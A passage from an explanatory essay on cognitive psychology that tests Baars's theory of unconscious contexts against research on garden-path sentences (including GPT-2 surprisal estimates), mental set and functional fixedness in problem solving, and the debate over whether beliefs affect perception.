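| Reading time before moving forward | next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Frequency of looking back | critical word | 92% | 8% |
| Frequency of looking back | next word | 102% | 21% |
| Total time when readers looked back | critical word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Total time when readers looked back | next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

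Surprisal therefore comes close to explaining the small delay when people read straight on, but it explains very little of the rereading. The main exception in forward reading was the construction in the ship sentence, which slowed people by 33 milliseconds on the next word, while GPT-2 predicted a delay of 11.

Better language models are unlikely to fix this, because larger ones trained on more text predicted smaller garden-path effects. A different formula for converting bits into time would not help either, because no formula based on surprisal alone can give different times for equally surprising words. When people looked back, the average time was 802 milliseconds for words of 12 to 15 bits in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds for garden-path sentences with equally surprising critical words.

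The good fit for forward reading calls for some caution because researchers cannot decide who will look back. When people read on, they may have already found the correct parse or never noticed a problem. But the overall pattern is hard to explain if people only adjust their beliefs a little at every word. It fits better with the idea that they keep one parse, or a few, and sometimes discover that none can be right, so they have to rebuild one they had dropped or build one they had never considered. This is close to what Baars means by commitment.

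Readers also seem to commit more strongly to a wrong parse the longer they hold it. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) found that people recovered easily when adjectives before the noun lengthened the ambiguous phrase, but had trouble when the extra words came after the noun. "The brown and graceful deer" is about as long as "the deer that was brown and graceful", but in the second phrase the reader gives "deer" a role in the sentence several words earlier.

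### Wrong readings that survive

A reader's wrong interpretation of a garden-path sentence may persist even after the reader recovers from it. Christianson and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods". On the correct parse, the deer ran, and the sentence doesn't say what Bill hunted. After each sentence, students answered a question such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" and rated their confidence. They often said yes, with confidence.

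This could be an ordinary inference. If a man is hunting and the only animal mentioned is a deer, it is reasonable to suppose he is hunting it. The researchers therefore included a control, "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", and varied how hard the garden path was. As in Ferreira and Henderson's study, people were less likely to recover fully when the ambiguous phrase was longer. They were also less likely to keep the wrong reading when it was implausible, as when the deer "paced in the zoo".

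The control alone doesn't rule out inference, because the pheasant gives Bill something else to hunt. Verbs such as "dress" provide better evidence. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", the correct parse leaves "dressed" without an object, which in English means that Anna dressed herself. Readers didn't need to infer whom she dressed, yet they often ended up believing that she had dressed the baby.

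Huang and colleagues found similar mistakes in a much larger group. When a question tested whether people had abandoned the wrong parse, only 44 per cent of answers were correct for sentences like the earlier one about the girl and the lamb, and 37 per cent for sentences like "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm". The same people answered 91 per cent of questions about the ordinary sentences correctly, so they were not simply careless.

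Perhaps these readers never found the correct parse, or found it but kept the old interpretation too. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, used two eye-movement experiments to separate these possibilities. In one, a later "himself" or "herself" either matched or didn't match the gender of the person it referred to under the correct parse. Readers had trouble with a mismatch even after a garden path, which indicates that they had built the correct structure. The researchers concluded that remnants of the old structure had survived alongside it.

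Baars's explanation of the ship sentence may contain such a remnant. He paraphrases it as "The ship which sailed past the harbor sank" and says that "which" is optional. But English speakers can't leave out "which" there, just as they can't shorten "The man who left was angry" to "The man left was angry". They can leave out "which was", as Baars correctly does in his other examples. In his paraphrase, the ship still does the sailing, as in the mistaken first parse.

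Lingering interpretations don't fit easily with Baars's account of what happens when a context fails. In his model, a strong surprise breaks up the failed context and drives out the conscious content that depended on it. If Slattery and colleagues are right, part of the old interpretation survives. This need not violate his rule that the workspace admits only consistent contents. Although the two parses are incompatible, a reader can consistently believe both that Bill hunted the deer and that the deer ran into the woods.

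### Habit, probability or context

A fixed habit of one grammatical processor would work the same way whatever else the person knew. The experiments with evidence and apples make it unlikely that such a habit fully explains how adults read these sentences, though it may come closer to explaining how young children understand them. In 1999, Trueswell and colleagues gave five-year-olds instructions like the one about the apple, using toy frogs. The children often moved a frog to the empty napkin even when there were two frogs and "on the napkin" was needed to tell them apart.

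If the preference is a learned probability, it should change with experience. In 2013, Alex Fine and colleagues reported that people slowed down less as they read more reduced relatives during an experiment. Later researchers had difficulty repeating the result, and in 2021 Grusha Prasad and Tal Linzen found that separating such learning from people getting faster at the task requires a very large number of participants. The evidence that rapid learning changes the preference is therefore weak. A lifetime of reading is more likely to have shaped it, since past-tense verbs after an opening noun are far more common than reduced relatives.

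A probability could also describe how likely a context is to take hold, so evidence for probabilities is not necessarily evidence against contexts. It is more useful to distinguish the general preference for a main verb from the particular parse that a reader adopts. The preference is probably a learned, graded tendency. The parse is a better candidate for a context because it represents the ship as the one doing the sailing, can be mistaken, and affects how she understands the words that follow. She is conscious of a ship sailing past a harbour, but probably not of having chosen a main verb.

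However, the parse does not quite fit Baars's theory, in which people tend to become conscious of an assumption when something strongly violates it. "Sank" violates the parse about as strongly as a word can, yet most readers notice only that something is wrong. They usually need someone to explain what they had assumed about "sailed".

Baars's story about Napoleon's ships could provide a better test. Experimenters could have one group read a version with one ship and another group a version with three, give both groups another task until the story had faded from consciousness, and then record their eye movements as they read the ship sentence for the first time. If a fixed habit determines the first parse, both groups should have the same initial trouble at "sank". If probability fully explains the difficulty, the three-ship story should help only as much as it makes "sank" more predictable.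 Baars's theory would gain support if, in people who had not been thinking about the number of ships, the three-ship story greatly reduced rereading, beyond what the change in surprisal predicted.

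## Mental set and fixedness in problem solving

Readers who get stuck on the sentence about the ship miss a parse that is available to them. Baars calls this fixedness and says it occurs in every kind of problem solving, from puzzles to politics and war. He writes that the solution is "literally impossible to perceive" within the context that causes the fixedness.

One of Baars's examples is a child who says "Nobody don't like me". His mother corrects him eight times, and each time he repeats the sentence unchanged. When she asks him to listen carefully, he says "Nobody don't likes me". But the child may not yet have learned the grammar he needs, in which case he had no solution for a context to block. To demonstrate fixedness, an experimenter has to show that the person would probably have found the solution without the supposed obstacle.

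### The water jars

In 1942, the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published a series of experiments in which people measured out water with three unmarked jars. In the first practice problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal was 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice, which leaves 100 units (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). The same rule solved all the other practice problems.

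Luchins then gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3, with a goal of 20. The rule still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling the first jar and pouring from it into the third is simpler (23 − 3 = 20). After another problem with two solutions, he gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 and asked for 25. The practised rule gives 42, and only the short method works.

Luchins called the effect of the practice *Einstellung*, which psychologists translate from German as "mental set". In *Einstellungs-Effekte*, Luchins and Luchins (1996) report results for 79 students from the original research. On the first two problems with two solutions, 82 per cent of the students' answers used the long rule. On the problem that required the short method, 56 per cent failed to find it within two and a half minutes.

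Those figures do not show how many people would have missed the short method without the practice. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by comparing 81 students who first solved between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two test problems | Solved the problem that required it |
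|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

24 per cent of the untrained students missed the short method at least once in the first two test problems, compared with 73 per cent of those who had solved five practice problems. A single practice problem had almost the same effect as five. But the groups averaged fewer than 14 people, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

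Using the long rule when a shorter one is available is not necessarily a failure. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that someone who has learned the long rule can apply it in a few seconds, and might need longer to look for a better one. Crooks and McNeil had also told their students to work quickly.

This objection does not apply to the problem that required the short method, because the long rule gives the wrong answer there. That problem is therefore a better test of fixedness, and most people passed it unless they had practised a lot. Luchins and Luchins also found a weaker effect on repeating the experiment with 129 students. Only 6 per cent of those who worked on paper with the original time limit failed the problem, though that group had just 18 people. With a limit of 100 seconds, 22 per cent failed. Luchins and Luchins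 suggested that the later students knew more mathematics, that schools had come to rely less on drill, and that some students might have heard of the jars.

### The candle and the box

Mental set can arise without a rule or a series of practice problems. In experiments published in English in 1945, the German psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to fix three small candles to a door at eye level. The objects on the table included tacks, matches and three small cardboard boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and use them as shelves.

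All seven people given empty boxes solved the problem, compared with only three of the seven whose boxes contained the candles, tacks and matches. These groups were tiny, but Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with 57 people in 1952 and got a similar result: 86 per cent solved it with empty boxes and 41 per cent with full ones. Duncker called this functional fixedness, because seeing an object serve one function makes it harder to think of another.

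Familiar words can also interfere with problem solving. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) asked people to solve anagrams by making a five-letter word that included three letters printed together in the middle. People did worse when those three letters already spelled a word.

The full box is a more plausible example of a context than the jar rule, because people probably don't think "this is a container" while they look for a way to mount a candle. Duncker showed that the contents of the box affected whether people found the solution, but he did not establish what they were conscious of. The same result could occur if some of them consciously dismissed the box as already in use.

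### What the solver doesn't know

Calling a mental set unconscious could mean that the solver doesn't know the rule, doesn't know that the rule is guiding her search, or can't stop it from doing so. Baars only needs to claim that she doesn't know the rule is guiding her search.

The people in Luchins's experiments knew the rule, since they kept using it, but Baars's account can still hold because the unconscious context could be the assumption that each new problem is of the same kind as the last. That assumption represents something, can be mistaken and affects which solutions come to mind. An inability to stop using the rule would not show that the context is unconscious, since someone with a song stuck in her head can't get rid of it but is fully aware of it.

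Luchins's results can't establish whether people knew what was influencing them, because a written answer doesn't show how the person searched for it. Experiments with chess players provide better evidence. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe two studies they published in 2008. They asked players to find White's shortest forced win in a position with two forced wins. One was a "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that strong players know well, in which White gives up the queen to trap the king behind its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. All the players soon saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter.

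Half of the International Masters found the three-move win, compared with 18 per cent of the slightly weaker Masters and none of the still weaker Candidate Masters. The researchers then moved one black bishop, which made the smothered mate impossible but left the shorter win available. Everyone at these three levels now found it. The experiment is a good test of fixedness because the players were capable of finding the solution, and only the familiar idea kept some of them from seeing it.

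The experts who had already worked on the first position took an average of 78 seconds to find the win in the second. Another group of experts, who saw only the second position, took 37 seconds.

The researchers also tracked the eye movements of Candidate Masters. Even while these players said they were searching for a shorter win, they kept looking at squares that mattered only to the smothered mate and spent little time on those that mattered only to the alternative. Bilalić and McLeod (2014) report in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* that the five players were shocked to learn what they had missed. One insisted that it must have been a different position, because he would have noticed such a simple solution.

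This is the best evidence in this field for Baars's claim that contexts act unconsciously, because the players' reports of their search conflict with their eye movements. But it doesn't quite prove that they were unaware of the influence. A player could sincerely try to find a shorter win while noticing that the smothered mate kept coming back to mind. The players' shock shows that they didn't know they had missed a solution, which is different from being unaware of what made them miss it. Experimenters could test this awareness by interrupting players at random moments and asking what they had just been considering.

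The players were also conscious of the smothered mate, at least when they first reported it, so it would not have been a context at that moment. It could have become one later if it kept directing their attention after they stopped thinking of it. The eye movements fit this explanation, but they can't show when a player stopped thinking of the smothered mate.

Other results suggest that people can sometimes stop a set from steering them. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave novices and experts positions with a familiar move and a better one elsewhere on the board. People who chose the familiar move kept looking at it, but the experts who found the better move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

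Baars therefore exaggerates when he says that a fixated person can't possibly perceive the solution. He could reply that anyone who finds it must have changed contexts first, but this argument would be circular without independent evidence of the change.

### Warnings, new descriptions and breaks

According to Baars, people escape from fixedness only by changing the context or giving up on the task. A warning alone can help. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that when Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short method. This may suggest that they had not realized they were acting out of habit, since otherwise the warning would have told them nothing new. But they could also have taken it as a hint that he wanted a shorter answer, which they might have seen no reason to look for before.

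Making the task more concrete has had mixed results. Shulman describes how Luchins and Luchins (1950) tried, with little success, to weaken the set by giving people real jars and liquid. More recently, *Einstellung defused* compared people who used real jars at a sink with people who worked without them, and found that handling the jars reduced the effect.

In 1966, Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg found that people solved the candle problem faster when the experimenters labelled the box as well as the tacks inside it. The label did not mention shelves, but it probably helped people think of the box as a separate object. That is a small change of context in Baars's sense, though people may have been conscious of the label all along.

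People also put a problem aside, hoping the answer will come to them later, which psychologists call incubation. In 2009, Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined the results of 117 studies and found that breaks help. The average benefit was about 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who took a break would do better than about 61 per cent of people who did not. Breaks helped more with tasks that require many different ideas than with puzzles with one hidden solution, and they helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand.

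A break may help by letting people forget a wrong idea. In 1989, Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave people picture puzzles with misleading clues. People who waited before trying again solved more of the puzzles they had missed, and they remembered fewer of the clues. This fits Baars's view that the old context has to weaken before another can replace it. But it doesn't show that the context was unconscious, because forgetting a misleading clue would help just as much if the person had been conscious of it the whole time.

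Forgetting probably does not fully explain why breaks help. Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped less when people spent them on a demanding task, although such a task should be especially good at making them forget a wrong idea. Perhaps people continue to work on the problem unconsciously, or return to it whenever their minds are free. The evidence that breaks help is fairly strong, but it does not show whether the obstacle was unconscious.

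### Assumptions in science

Baars believes that whole scientific communities can be fixated in the same way. He draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists normally work within a "paradigm", a shared framework of goals, methods and assumptions. People with different paradigms can misunderstand each other even when they use the same words. In Kuhn's example, part of what some people meant by "earth" was something that stays in place, so when they called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved, they were not just mistaken.

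Baars treats a paradigm as a conceptual context. Two paradigms differ in many assumptions at once, but a scientist can be conscious of only a small part of her own paradigm at any moment. Baars suggests that this is why scientists find it hard to change paradigms, and why they tend to change suddenly.

Baars relies mainly on Einstein. But Einstein published his remark about absolute time and the unconscious in 1949, more than forty years after his theory of relativity, and he was describing other people's minds as well as his own. In another passage that Baars quotes, Einstein says that James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz held to mechanics as the basis of physics "in their conscious thinking". This counts against Baars, because it means they were aware of the assumption that Einstein considered wrong.

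Absolute time was also discussed openly. Newton stated the assumption in 1687, Ernst Mach attacked it in 1883, and Henri Poincaré questioned the meaning of simultaneity in 1898. A physicist could still have relied on the assumption without thinking of it, which is all Baars requires. To show that this happened, historians would need evidence from the time, such as notebooks in which someone tried to solve a problem and never considered giving up absolute time.

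Stories about scientific revolutions also have no equivalent of Luchins's untrained group. We don't know how many physicists would have thought of relativity if they had never learned Newton's theory, and probably very few could have. The stories are selected with hindsight, too. Scientists take for granted many assumptions that turn out to be correct, and nobody later calls those scientists fixated. Baars himself says that fixedness is visible only from outside it.

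Darwin expected experienced naturalists to resist his theory and younger ones to judge it more fairly. Baars takes this as a sign that the older naturalists could not consider the alternative. But David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found in 1978 that age explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in British scientists' acceptance of the theory. Although age is only a rough guide to how firmly a naturalist held his assumptions, the result makes the anecdote less persuasive.

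Bilalić and McLeod offer a better kind of example, in which one comparison serves as a control for another. The nineteenth-century neurologist Paul Broca found that French brains were smaller on average than German ones, and attributed this to body size. When he found that women's brains were smaller than men's, he did not make the same correction, so his standards changed with the conclusion. But in a passage that Stephen Jay Gould quotes, Broca did consider women's smaller bodies, and argued that they could not be the whole explanation because women were less intelligent. He therefore stated openly the assumption that misled him, and if anything was unconscious, it was his failure to treat the two comparisons alike.

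Kuhn also claims that scientists with different paradigms see different things when they look in the same direction. For example, one may see a weight falling slowly on the end of a string, while another sees a pendulum. Kuhn compares changing paradigms to the sudden reversal of an ambiguous figure, and Baars adds the Necker cube as an example. But the drawing looks different when the cube reverses, while a clock on the wall presumably looks the same to someone after they accept relativity. Kuhn's two scientists may see the same swinging weight and disagree only about how to describe it.

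## Expectation in perception and the dispute over cognitive penetration

If Kuhn's two scientists really see different things when they look at a swinging weight, their theories have changed how it looks to them. Psychologists call such an effect cognitive penetration, an influence of beliefs or desires on perceptual processing itself and not only on attention, memory or judgement. Baars holds that unconscious expectations shape everything people see, but most of the expectations in his visual examples are not beliefs, because people can't get rid of them by changing their minds. His theory may therefore not depend on cognitive penetration.

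### Light, walls and cubes

In one of Baars's examples, someone in a small, well-lit cinema looks at a metal disk that looks white. A person nearby lights a cigarette, the smoke reveals a narrow beam of light aimed exactly at the disk, and the disk now looks black. This is the Gelb effect, which the psychologist Adhémar Gelb described in 1929. A black surface in strong light can send as much light to the eye as a white surface in weak light, so the visual system must estimate the lighting to work out the disk's shade. Until the smoke reveals the beam, the visual system assumes that the lighting is the same everywhere, and this assumption is the context.

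In the usual laboratory version, the experimenter holds white paper next to the disk, inside the beam, and the disk then looks black or dark grey. When the experimenter takes the paper away, the disk looks white again, although the observer now knows about the beam. So the presence of the paper makes the disk look darker, and knowing about the beam is not enough to do this. Baars says that people see the disk as black once they have seen the smoke, but he doesn't say whether it stays black after the smoke clears. If it stayed black, that would be much better evidence that knowledge can change what people see.

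The Ames room gives a similar result. Someone who has read that its walls are trapezoids still sees an ordinary room, and people in it still seem to grow and shrink. Baars's ping-pong balls can correct the mistake, but they give the eyes new evidence, so a belief need not have changed what the observer sees. One report suggests that feelings can have an effect. In 1952, Warren Wittreich found that some recently married people saw less distortion in their spouse than in a stranger. But he relied on what they told him, and they may have been reluctant to say that their spouse looked distorted.

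Baars uses the Necker cube to show that a recent experience can favour one interpretation of a drawing over another. He prints it beside a picture of a construction worker on a raised platform, seen from below. After looking at the worker for several seconds, he says, people tend to see the cube from below as well. Otherwise they tend to see it from above, which he attributes to their usually having seen such objects from that angle. In 1992, Gerald Long, Thomas Toppino and a colleague found that the effect of an earlier picture depends on how long people look at it. A short look at an unambiguous cube made people more likely to see the ambiguous one the same way, but a long look had the opposite effect. Baars counts both effects as contextual.

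### The red six of spades

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, tested people's expectations about the colours of playing cards, which almost everyone knows. They showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five cards each, one to four of them trick cards in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black three of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on, up to one second if necessary. The students reported everything they saw or thought they saw, and the experimenters moved on to the next card once a student identified the current one correctly twice in a row.

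The students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise the normal cards and 114 to recognise the trick cards. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but they missed about a tenth of the trick cards even when they could look for a second. All but one of the students mistook at least one trick card for an ordinary one, for example by calling a red six of spades "the six of spades" or "the six of hearts". One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Sixteen students became confused even when they saw a card for long enough that they would normally have recognised it. One of them, after seeing a red spade for 300 milliseconds, was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

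Seeing trick cards made later ones easier to recognise. Students needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card if it was the first card of any kind they saw, and 420 if they had seen only normal cards, so practice with normal cards alone did not help. They needed 230 milliseconds after one trick card and 84 after two or three. Baars's account of violated contexts would predict this pattern.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114 milliseconds. No student saw more than four trick cards, so at most half of the trick cards could have followed two or three others, and a simple average of the times would be about 190 milliseconds or higher. Bruner and Postman may have used another kind of average for the main comparison. Either way, the trick cards were harder, but we should not rely much on the claim that they took four times as long. The explanation is also uncertain.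 Horner and Tung re-examined the experiment in 2011 and concluded that their findings did not fit the idea that people resist seeing incongruous things. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, classifies their result as mixed.

### Rats, loaves and mailboxes

A perceptual set is a readiness to see things in a particular way. In 1961, Richard Bugelski and Delia Alampay tested it with a line drawing that looks like either a rat or a bald man wearing glasses. People who had first been shown drawings of animals were more likely to report a rat, and people who had first been shown drawings of human faces were more likely to report a man.

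Palmer (1975), in *The effects of contextual scenes on the identification of objects*, studied an everyday kind of expectation by showing people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly flashing a picture of a single object. The object either belonged in the scene, like a loaf of bread, or did not, like a drum. Some of the misplaced objects looked like ones that would have fitted, such as an American mailbox, which has much the same outline as a loaf. People identified about 80 per cent of the objects that belonged in the scene and about 40 per cent of those that did not.

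Guessing alone could produce this difference. Suppose people see the object clearly on 40 per cent of trials and see only a rounded shape on the rest. After seeing a kitchen, they might guess "bread" on two-thirds of the unclear trials. They would then be right about the loaf 80 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) and right about the mailbox 40 per cent of the time, even though the kitchen had not changed what they saw.

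Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson tested this explanation in 1998 by asking people to choose between two objects that were equally likely, or equally unlikely, to be in the scene. Knowing the scene then could not help them guess, and they were no better at identifying objects that belonged there than those that did not. This suggests that much of the benefit Palmer found came from guessing, although his participants saw the scene before the object rather than with it.

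### What the students actually saw

Guessing is one of several explanations for the playing card results. Suppose a student looks at a black three of hearts and says "three of spades". Her expectation may have changed how the symbols looked to her. It may instead have led her to attend to their colour and neglect their shape, or brought the word "spades" to mind because black cards are usually spades or clubs. She may also have suspected that the card was a black heart but given the answer that seemed more sensible. Only the change in how the symbols looked would be cognitive penetration.

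Some of the students' remarks suggest that they saw the card correctly but identified it wrongly. Six called red spades "hearts" or black hearts "spades" while complaining that the symbols were the wrong way round. They could hardly have noticed this without seeing which way the points faced.

Other remarks are better evidence of a change in appearance. Students described the red spades and clubs as purple, brown, "olive drab" or "lighter than black, blacker than red". Half of the students gave such answers for red trick cards, compared with 15 per cent for normal red cards, although Bruner and Postman had painted both with the same red. Expectation may therefore have altered the colour they saw. But colours are hard to judge at such short exposures, and a student who was unsure whether a card was red or black may have chosen a word for something in between.

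### The argument that vision is closed to belief

In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perceptual systems are encapsulated, meaning that each draws on its own limited store of information and can't consult everything else the person believes. In 1999, Zenon Pylyshyn restricted the claim to what he called early vision, the stage that works out the shapes and positions of surfaces before a person recognises what they belong to. He accepted that beliefs influence where people direct their attention beforehand and what they take the object to be afterwards. One can set out the argument in steps:

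1. If early vision could use a person's beliefs, a firm belief about what is in front of her should affect how it looks.
2. In many illusions, it doesn't. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them.
3. People see more than the light reaching their eyes strictly determines, but fixed assumptions within the visual system are enough to explain this.
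4. When a belief does seem to change what people see, it has really changed what they attend to, or how they identify, remember or describe what they see.
5. Early vision therefore doesn't use beliefs.

Fodor also suggested why evolution might have favoured this arrangement. An animal has to notice a predator quickly, even where it doesn't expect one. If its visual system drew on all its beliefs first, the animal would notice things more slowly and be more inclined to see what it expected.

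The second step is true, but it shows only that visual evidence can override a belief, not that the belief never reaches the visual system. Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers, who argued against encapsulation in 2016, also relied on evidence from neuroscience that later stages of processing affect earlier ones. Nobody disputes that many nerve fibres run from higher brain areas down to the visual areas. But as Firestone and Scholl (2016) point out in *Cognition does not affect perception*, the visual areas are also active when people imagine or remember things, so a signal that reaches them may not be affecting sight.

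The fourth step matters most. It is a claim about many experiments, and one clear exception would refute it.

### Three attempts to find an exception

In 1988, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that people can reverse the Necker cube at will by changing their assumptions about what it depicts. Firestone and Scholl reply that people do it by moving their attention. Later experiments indicated that the cube reverses depending on which corner people attend to, because a surface tends to look nearer when they attend to it. Knowing that a figure is reversible does make a difference, though. In experiments by Irvin Rock and colleagues, about half of the people who had not been told this reported no reversal during the first minute. Someone who knows there is a second interpretation has a reason to search for it, so the knowledge could still work through attention.

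Churchland also pointed out that experience can retrain the visual system, as when people adapt to goggles that invert the world. Fodor could accept this, because spending several days moving around in goggles is different from being told that the world is upside down. The same reply applies to cultural differences in illusions. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues reported that the Müller-Lyer illusion was much weaker in some societies than in others, and suggested that people learn it by growing up among rectangular buildings. Even if they were right, the illusion would come from years of looking at corners rather than from a belief about them.

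In 2025, Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued that culture probably does not create the Müller-Lyer illusion. Some animals seem to experience it, as do people who feel the figures by touch, and children born blind experience it soon after surgery gives them sight. But experience may matter more for other figures. In a 2025 preprint, Ivan Kroupin and colleagues used a pattern of short lines that people can see as rectangles or circles. Most participants in Britain and the United States saw rectangles first, while most in rural Himba villages in Namibia saw circles.

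Fiona Macpherson, another philosopher, relied in 2012 on an experiment that John Delk and Samuel Fillenbaum published in 1965. They cut shapes out of a single sheet of orange-red paper and asked people to adjust a coloured background until each shape blended into it. People chose a redder background for hearts and lips than for shapes that are not usually red. Karl Duncker had found a similar effect in 1939, according to Bruner and Postman. He lit a green felt leaf and a green felt donkey with a hidden red lamp, and asked people to match the colour of each on a wheel with green, orange and white sectors. They used 60 degrees of green to match the leaf and 39 to match the donkey.

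Macpherson argued that mistaken judgement is an unlikely explanation when people compare two colours side by side. She suggested that the belief that hearts are red produces a faint mental image of red, which then mixes with the input from the eyes. If so, beliefs could change visual experience without entering early vision. Pylyshyn could accept this, but Firestone and Scholl could not, because they deny that beliefs change what people see at any stage.

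The evidence for the colour effect is now weaker than it looked in 2012. By then, other researchers had reported that a grey picture of a banana looks slightly yellow. In 2019, J. J. Valenti and Firestone tested this by showing people displays such as a grey disk, a grey banana and a slightly bluish banana, and asking which object was the odd one out. If people see a yellow tinge in bananas, the bluish banana should look about as grey as the disk, and the grey banana should stand out. Instead, people picked the bluish banana. This result does not explain Delk and Fillenbaum's findings, but it makes a large effect of knowledge on perceived colour unlikely.

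The psychologist Gary Lupyan argues that words can change perception. In 2013, he and Emily Ward used continuous flash suppression to hide pictures from people. People were better at detecting a hidden picture of a kangaroo if they had just heard the word "kangaroo". Firestone and Scholl think the word may have activated people's memory of what kangaroos look like, making it easier to recognise faint traces as an object. Lupyan could accept nearly all of this and still say that using a remembered shape to detect an object *is* perception. They disagree partly about where perception ends, and a better experiment might not settle that.

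### Six ways to be misled

The dispute goes back at least to the 1940s, when Bruner and Goodman (1947), in *Value and Need as Organizing Factors in Perception*, reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard disks of the same size, and that poor children exaggerated the size more than rich ones. The study started a movement called the New Look, which claimed to find effects of needs and values throughout perception. But when other researchers repeated the coin experiment in 1949, they found the effect only if people judged the coins from memory. Enthusiasm for such research had faded by the 1970s.

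It revived in the 1990s. Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that reported effects of this kind, and Firestone (2019), in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”*, quotes authors who thought the matter settled. Firestone and Scholl argue that six mistakes can account for these reports. They support each one with follow-up experiments:

| Possible mistake | Original report | What happened in a follow-up |
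|---|---|---|
| Testing only for an effect where the theory predicts one | Thinking about unethical actions makes a room look darker | The effect also appeared where a visual effect should have cancelled out |
| Confusing perception with judgement | Throwing a heavy ball makes a target look farther away | The effect appeared when people took "nonvisual factors" into account, but not when they reported how far away the target looked |
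| Overlooking people's wish to give the expected answer | Wearing a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper | The effect disappeared when people thought the backpack held monitoring equipment |
| Using pictures that differ in simpler ways | Black faces look darker than white faces of equal average brightness | The difference remained when the faces were too blurred for most people to tell that they differed in race |
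| Overlooking attention | Success at golf makes the hole look larger | The effect disappeared when something drew attention away from the hole |
| Confusing perception with memory | Words about morality are easier to see | Words about clothing showed the same advantage, probably because related words prime one another |

The test for the unethical actions is named after the painter El Greco, whose figures have strangely long bodies. People once suggested that an eye defect made the world look stretched to him, but this can't explain the long figures, because his canvas would have looked stretched too. If he had matched the figures on it to the people in front of him, the two distortions would have cancelled out and the paintings would look normal to us.

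The same reasoning applies to the darkened room. Suppose thinking about an unethical action makes everything look 10 points darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white. A room with a brightness of 50 would then look like 40, so people who rate it with a number should say 40. But if they choose a matching grey patch instead, they should pick one that is also 50, because that patch would look like 40 too, and the effect should disappear. When Firestone and Scholl tried this, people still picked a darker patch after thinking about unethical actions, so the difference could not have come from how dark the room looked.

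Firestone and Scholl found the same thing when they tested a report that people see a gap between two poles as narrower while holding a wide rod. In the original experiment, people judged the gap by telling the experimenter how far to extend a tape measure. Firestone and Scholl had them adjust the width of a second gap instead. If the rod made gaps look narrower, it should have affected both gaps and the effect should have cancelled out, but people still underestimated the first one.

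The El Greco test works only when a distortion would affect the measuring device as much as the thing being measured. Wanting chocolate might make chocolate look closer without changing how a tape measure looks. Even when the test reveals a non-visual effect, there could also be a small visual one. To find it, experimenters would need to check whether the difference between the groups became smaller when people used patches instead of numbers.

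### Replies and later experiments

The journal published 34 commentaries with *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). In *Perception, As You Make It*, Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017) objected that Firestone and Scholl treat vision as independent of context. The objection is partly unfair, because Firestone and Scholl accept that nearby objects, sounds and past visual experience affect what people see. They reject only the influence of states such as beliefs, desires and intentions.

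Firestone and Scholl's treatment of attention is easier to criticise. They compare shifting attention to switching off a light, which makes the room dark whatever the reason for doing it. The comparison works when someone simply attends to one corner of a cube, but it works less well if looking for a red car makes someone more sensitive to red wherever it appears, because then the content of her intention determines what changes. They admit that attention can sometimes help to determine which interpretation people see, but they set such cases aside, and critics can reasonably say that these cases matter most.

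The result with blurred faces is also disputed. Lewis Baker and Daniel Levin reported in 2016 that people could often tell the race of the blurred faces when they had to choose, so the blurring had not removed the information Firestone and Scholl meant to remove. Experiments with masked words have the same weakness when the test of awareness is not sensitive enough. Race may therefore still contribute to how dark the faces look, but the original experiment does not establish this.

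Some later experiments try to avoid these problems by measuring what people can do instead of asking how things look. In 2018, Jason Samaha, Lupyan and colleagues used black-and-white images that look like meaningless blotches until someone learns what they depict. People were better at judging whether two images were the same if they had learned what the images showed. The brain's electrical response to the second image was also larger about 120 milliseconds after it appeared, which is early enough to suggest an effect on vision. But people had to remember the first image until the second appeared, and attention can also affect the brain's response that early.

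In 2022, Pauline Rossel and colleagues asked people to adjust the blur of one picture until it matched another. When two pictures were equally blurred, the one whose content people could predict looked sharper to them. The El Greco problem doesn't arise here because only one of the pictures was predictable, so expectation would not have affected both equally and cancelled out. It is harder to rule out that people confused being able to recognise a picture with seeing it sharply.

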